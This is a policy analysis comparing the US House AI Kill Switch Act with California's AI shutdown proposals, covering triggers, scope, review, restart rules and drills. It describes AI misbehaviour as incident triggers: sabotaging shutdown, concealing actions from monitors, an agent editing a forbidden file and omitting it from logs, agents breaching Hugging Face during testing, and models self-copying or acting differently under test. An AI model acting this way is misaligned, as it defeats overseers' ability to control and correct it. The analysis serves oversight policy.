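The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed American draft. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. On 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, someone will have to reintroduce it, though by then Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post there.

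California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published a rival plan on 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It recommends state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's life, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Five days later, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The state does not yet have the power to order a shutdown, because legislators do not return until 7 December.

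| | House bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder** | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| **Trigger** | A listed incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the developer cannot or will not act |
| **Target** | Costly systems with high revenue | Large developers' models, including in training |
| **Measures** | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
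| **Deadline** | No fixed number of hours | Immediate effect |
| **Review** | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court, which may suspend the order |
| **Restart** | No provision | The state lifts the order once the imminent danger has passed |
| **Rehearsal** | No drills required | Regular independent tests |

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it turns off and when that is justified. The House bill is clear about who may use the switch, but much less clear about the other two questions.

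### Who gives the order

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Giving the power to one official avoids the confusion of South Korea's Article 60, which gives the same power to the head of every central agency. But the person who first notices a dangerous system will probably work several levels below a cabinet secretary.

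American workplace law has a similar weakness. A federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger at a factory may warn the workers and the employer but cannot close the site. As Perez explains, the inspector can only recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a court to act. By contrast, a federal mine inspector can order people out of the dangerous area at once under the Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. The difference matters most when the employer thinks the inspector is wrong. An AI inspector who could only recommend court action might still be waiting for an order while an agent copied itself to other computers.

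The Clean Air Act offers a compromise. The federal environmental regulator normally has to sue, but if there is no time to do so, it may issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. An AI statute could similarly let a duty officer impose a narrow restriction for, say, 72 hours, and require the head of the agency to approve any longer or broader restriction.

If more people held the power to stop a system, there would be more mistaken or malicious stops. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused just over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A railway can tolerate such delays, but a three-day shutdown of a model that hospitals use would be far more harmful, so the duty officer's power should cover individual accounts or capabilities rather than the whole model.

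A developer's engineers may see the danger before any official does. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from an inspector. California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge order one. The House bill gives AI engineers no comparable protection. California's recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would mainly help people who report a danger rather than people who stop one.

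### A trigger that is both too wide and too narrow

Under the House bill, the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
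- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second trigger is precise but takes effect very late. The last two require no harm. If a coding agent edited a file it had been instructed not to change, and left the edit out of its log, that might satisfy both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 20 million tasks a day and one in a million involves some concealment. The Secretary would then have about 20 covered incidents every day, and the trigger would no longer limit the power.

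The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation, so Anadolu Agency concluded that the July breach might not have triggered the law it helped to inspire. This gap may exist because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the bill does not require a controlled environment for "other structured testing".

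The Secretary also could not act on strong evidence that an incident was about to happen. The bill mentions a "credible risk" only when describing the graduated controls that companies might have to maintain. California's version is better here. It would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

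A drafter could fix the House trigger by setting two thresholds. Credible evidence that a system was evading its controls would justify a short, narrow restriction. A full shutdown would require evidence that serious harm was likely and that a narrower measure would not prevent it. The testing exclusion could end as soon as a system reached computers outside the test.

This would have drawbacks. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests so they can correct it, and some would test less ambitiously if an escape could lead to a government order. Companies and officials would also argue about which threshold applied, and a list of warning signs written today might omit the next danger.

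Somebody also has to interpret the evidence correctly. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The operators attributed them to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. Under the House bill, the Secretary could demand documents and investigate, but would learn of many incidents from the company's own reports, which are due within 15 days. The bill does not require the Secretary to consult anyone who has tested the system.

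California's plan relies more on outsiders. Licensed verification organisations would test models and give regulators their unredacted findings, and companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. But Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The governor's advisers suggest that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This would make it harder for companies to choose a lenient auditor, but officials would need to know which auditor suited each model, and developers would have to entrust valuable secrets to people they had not chosen.

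### Reaching the right system

The House bill applies to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company must also operate the system, offer it to others through an interface or hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

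The revenue condition may exclude the newest models, which are often the least understood. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have let the Secretary order it offline that month unless officials treated all Claude models as one technology. The thresholds also leave out models that a developer uses only internally, and companies that publish a model's weights without running it for customers. The Secretary could close some of these gaps in the required annual update to the definitions, but a drafter could close them at once by basing coverage on what a system can do as well as on what it earns. Someone would then have to test many more systems to find out which ones the law covers.

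The company that receives an order may be unable to stop even a well-defined target. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible switches at several levels, from the chips and buildings that run a system to the networks and software that let it act. The people who control a switch may not work for the developer. An official therefore has to find out where an incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked.

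In an emergency, it can take too long to find out which AI system is responsible. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an official with the power to shut down those agents would not have known which company to call.

The right measure also depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that its provider could restrict access or a network operator could block the criminal's internet address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once. Under the House bill, emergency orders go only to the covered company. If a thief ran a copy of the model on rented servers, an order to the developer would stop the developer's copy but leave the stolen one running.

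Perez proposes that developers keep the ability to stop a system at several points, and that officials have emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. California's plan would partly achieve this. Developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable agents, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. But the state acknowledges in its report that a model already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

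Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut, so cutting off the electricity works only if the operator cooperates or somebody disables the backup as well. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish disconnecting a single chip from disconnecting a whole data centre, which could cut off many customers who have nothing to do with the incident. A sudden loss of power might also destroy records that investigators need, and any copy of the system elsewhere would keep running. Cutting the power is therefore a last resort for a system whose location is known and which no gentler measure has stopped.

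For infrastructure powers to work, the government would need an up-to-date register of who controls each shutdown switch, with contacts who answer at night. Cloud companies would have to know more about what their customers run, which would somewhat reduce those customers' privacy. An attacker who could impersonate an official might also use the register to shut down healthy services. The government would still need another government's help to shut down a server abroad.

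### Services that depend on the system

In July 2013, a crew member parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec without setting enough hand brakes to hold it. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical circuits, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed, exploded and killed 47 people. As Perez recounts, regulators responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped.

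A hospital or power company that depended on an AI system could face a milder version of the same problem if the system went offline without warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about business continuity. The bill requires an order to be "proportionate", but it addresses the risk to critical infrastructure mainly in the part on rules for companies, which requires the Secretary to consider that risk. The emergency clause does not expressly require the Secretary to check what depends on the system before ordering a shutdown.

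Officials can choose a milder measure only if the company can carry it out. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The text requires companies to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. But when writing the rules, the Secretary must only consider throttling, disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup, and need not require them. If the rules omitted these options, the Secretary might face an emergency with only drastic measures available.

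Car regulators already use measures milder than a full stop. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles over the driver-assistance feature Autosteer, but the recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. An AI developer could similarly block an agent from running code but still let it answer questions. A partial restriction like this is less safe than a full stop if nobody yet knows how the system is causing harm.

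For essential services, the law could require a tested fallback, such as a second supplier, staff who can do the work by hand, or an earlier version of the model. It could also let operations already under way finish safely. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, aircraft in the air could complete their flights. US workplace law allows people to remain in a dangerous plant to shut it down safely. The June 2026 suspension at first made no such exception for Anthropic's foreign engineers.

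Fallbacks cost money every year, although most organisations will seldom need them, and small hospitals may need help to afford them. An earlier version of a model, used as a fallback, may also have the same fault. But exempting essential services from shutdown would leave a dangerous system running where it could do the most harm. A working fallback also makes it reasonable to stop a system on weaker evidence, because a mistaken stop then does less damage, as in the expected-loss example.

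### Deadlines and fines

A company that receives an order under the House bill must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. These duties are useful, but the bill doesn't say within how many hours the company must stop the system. An order could set that limit, and a careful drafter would require orders to do so.

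The law also has to specify what happens if a developer does not confirm that it has stopped its system. In 1898, drivers on London's Metropolitan Railway had to stop when they ran over a small explosive charge that staff had placed on the track as a warning. If they saw no signal afterwards, they had to assume there was danger. An AI statute could similarly require a developer's cloud provider to suspend the system if the developer had not confirmed a stop by the deadline. This protects the public against a company that delays or has lost control, but a missed message could take down a system whose developer had already complied.

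The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The larger fine adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from a system would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The company would also risk a lawsuit by the Attorney General, and defying a court is far more serious. Even so, a fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would give the largest companies a stronger reason to obey, though it would also make a mistaken order harder to resist.

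Another clause could undo much of this. Under it, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause might mean that a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency owes nothing if it repaired the mechanism within 30 days. The grace period makes sense for a fault a company finds in a routine check, because it encourages honesty. It should not apply once an official has ordered a stop, though companies might then be slower to admit that their mechanism had failed.

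### Review and political misuse

A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill gives customers and members of the public no right to petition. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline. Under the bill, public-records laws do not cover nonpublic information that companies submit.

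This gives a hostile administration a good deal of discretion. The Secretary and the two officials consulted all serve the same president. If routine behaviour can count as a covered incident, they could act against a developer that had criticised the president and ignore the same behaviour at its competitors. Anthropic's claim of retaliation by the Pentagon succeeded before Judge Lin but failed in the appeals court that would hear cases under the bill. A court could enforce the requirement that orders be proportionate, but the company might lose its customers before the court ruled.

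A 2010 ruling shows how a court can check an emergency stop, and how little that may achieve. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal district court blocked the suspension as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, and the court thought this assumption required evidence about the others.

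The department then withdrew its order and issued a new one to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the first order. The industry lost much of the benefit of winning the injunction. Perez adds that the effects outlasted the moratorium. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

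The objection in *Hornbeck* would be weaker against an order covering every copy of one AI model. Oil rigs differ in equipment and crew, but copies of a model share the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, as with aircraft of a single design. Different safeguards can still make one version safer than another, as with Fable and Mythos. An order covering every developer's frontier models because one had failed would closely resemble the drilling moratorium, and officials would need separate evidence about each model.

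Several clauses would reduce the risk of misuse. An order could expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. The law could require officials to publish reasons specific to the system and explain why comparable systems may keep running. It could forbid a second order on the same facts unless the government had new evidence or had corrected the fault the court found in the first order. It could also give customers who suffered serious harm a right to a hearing.

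Each clause makes a justified stop harder to maintain. A judge who misunderstood technical evidence might let a dangerous model return, and a company might wait out the 14 days instead of repairing anything. Published reasons could show attackers how to exploit the flaw, so officials would have to show some details only to the court. Under California's plan, an order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. This is probably a reasonable compromise if the court can hear the case within days.

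### The way back

The House bill doesn't specify who may lift an order, what evidence a company must produce or when the order ends. A company could petition for reconsideration in the first 48 hours, but it would rarely have found and fixed a serious fault by then. After that it would depend on a court or on the Secretary's goodwill, as Anthropic depended on officials in June.

Aviation law has a better procedure. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European regulator the day after. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, with a directive that listed the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Repairing one component was not enough, because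 the problem involved flight-control software, a sensor, pilots' training and the way officials had certified the aircraft.

The agency grounded the aircraft on preliminary evidence but required proof that the danger had been removed before they could fly again, which is close to what Han and Boyle want for AI. The order set no date for the return, so Boeing could not simply wait. It also did not require investigators to finish their reports first. The agency had taken a similar approach in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 over battery faults. It let airlines resume flights after they modified the battery system, partly by enclosing the battery, although investigators had not yet explained why the batteries failed.

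An AI developer might likewise be unable to explain why a model misbehaved but able to show that new controls contained it. Officials should demand more evidence in such a case than they did for the 787, because a capable agent, unlike a battery, might look for a way around the controls and might behave well only while people were testing it.

California's plan at least provides for ending a shutdown order, which the state would lift once the imminent danger had passed. Taken literally, this condition would end the order as soon as it worked, because a model that is switched off poses no imminent danger. The condition should be that the danger would not return if the model restarted. The Office of Emergency Services would also have to investigate after each shutdown and update its safety guidance, which could help other developers avoid the same fault.

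A restart clause could require the developer to identify the failure as far as it can, correct or contain it, and pass tests run by someone who did not design the correction. The system would first return to a few users, under closer monitoring. Officials would have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to decide on each restart application, because a delay too short to make an aircraft obsolete could make an AI model obsolete. But the deadline would also pressure officials to approve a repair they did not fully understand, so they should be able to extend it once if they explain what evidence is missing.

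### Rehearsing the stop

In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, but it was designed to alert the driver rather than stop the train. When they saw little or no response and could not open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, passengers on another Underground train also climbed out, at Clapham Common, and investigators thought that a failure to learn from Holland Park might have contributed. As Perez notes, the alarms had worked, but nobody had told the passengers what was happening.

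A test of an AI shutdown should include the people around the system as well as the shutdown mechanism. The House bill requires companies to keep the ability to stop their models and lets the Secretary verify compliance after an order, but it does not require drills. Under California's plan, developers would have to show that they could shut down a model in an emergency. Independent testers would regularly check that the model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere, according to Al Bayan.

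A useful drill might begin with a simulated incident report at night. The duty officer would have to identify the system and reach the person who controls it. The developer would then stop the system, and a sample of customers would switch to their fallbacks. An observer would time each step and check for copies still running. Some drills should use the live system without warning, because recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. An hour's interruption every three months would take a system offline for less than 0.05% of the year. But an unannounced hour could hurt somebody who had no fallback, so the first drills should cover only customers known to have one.
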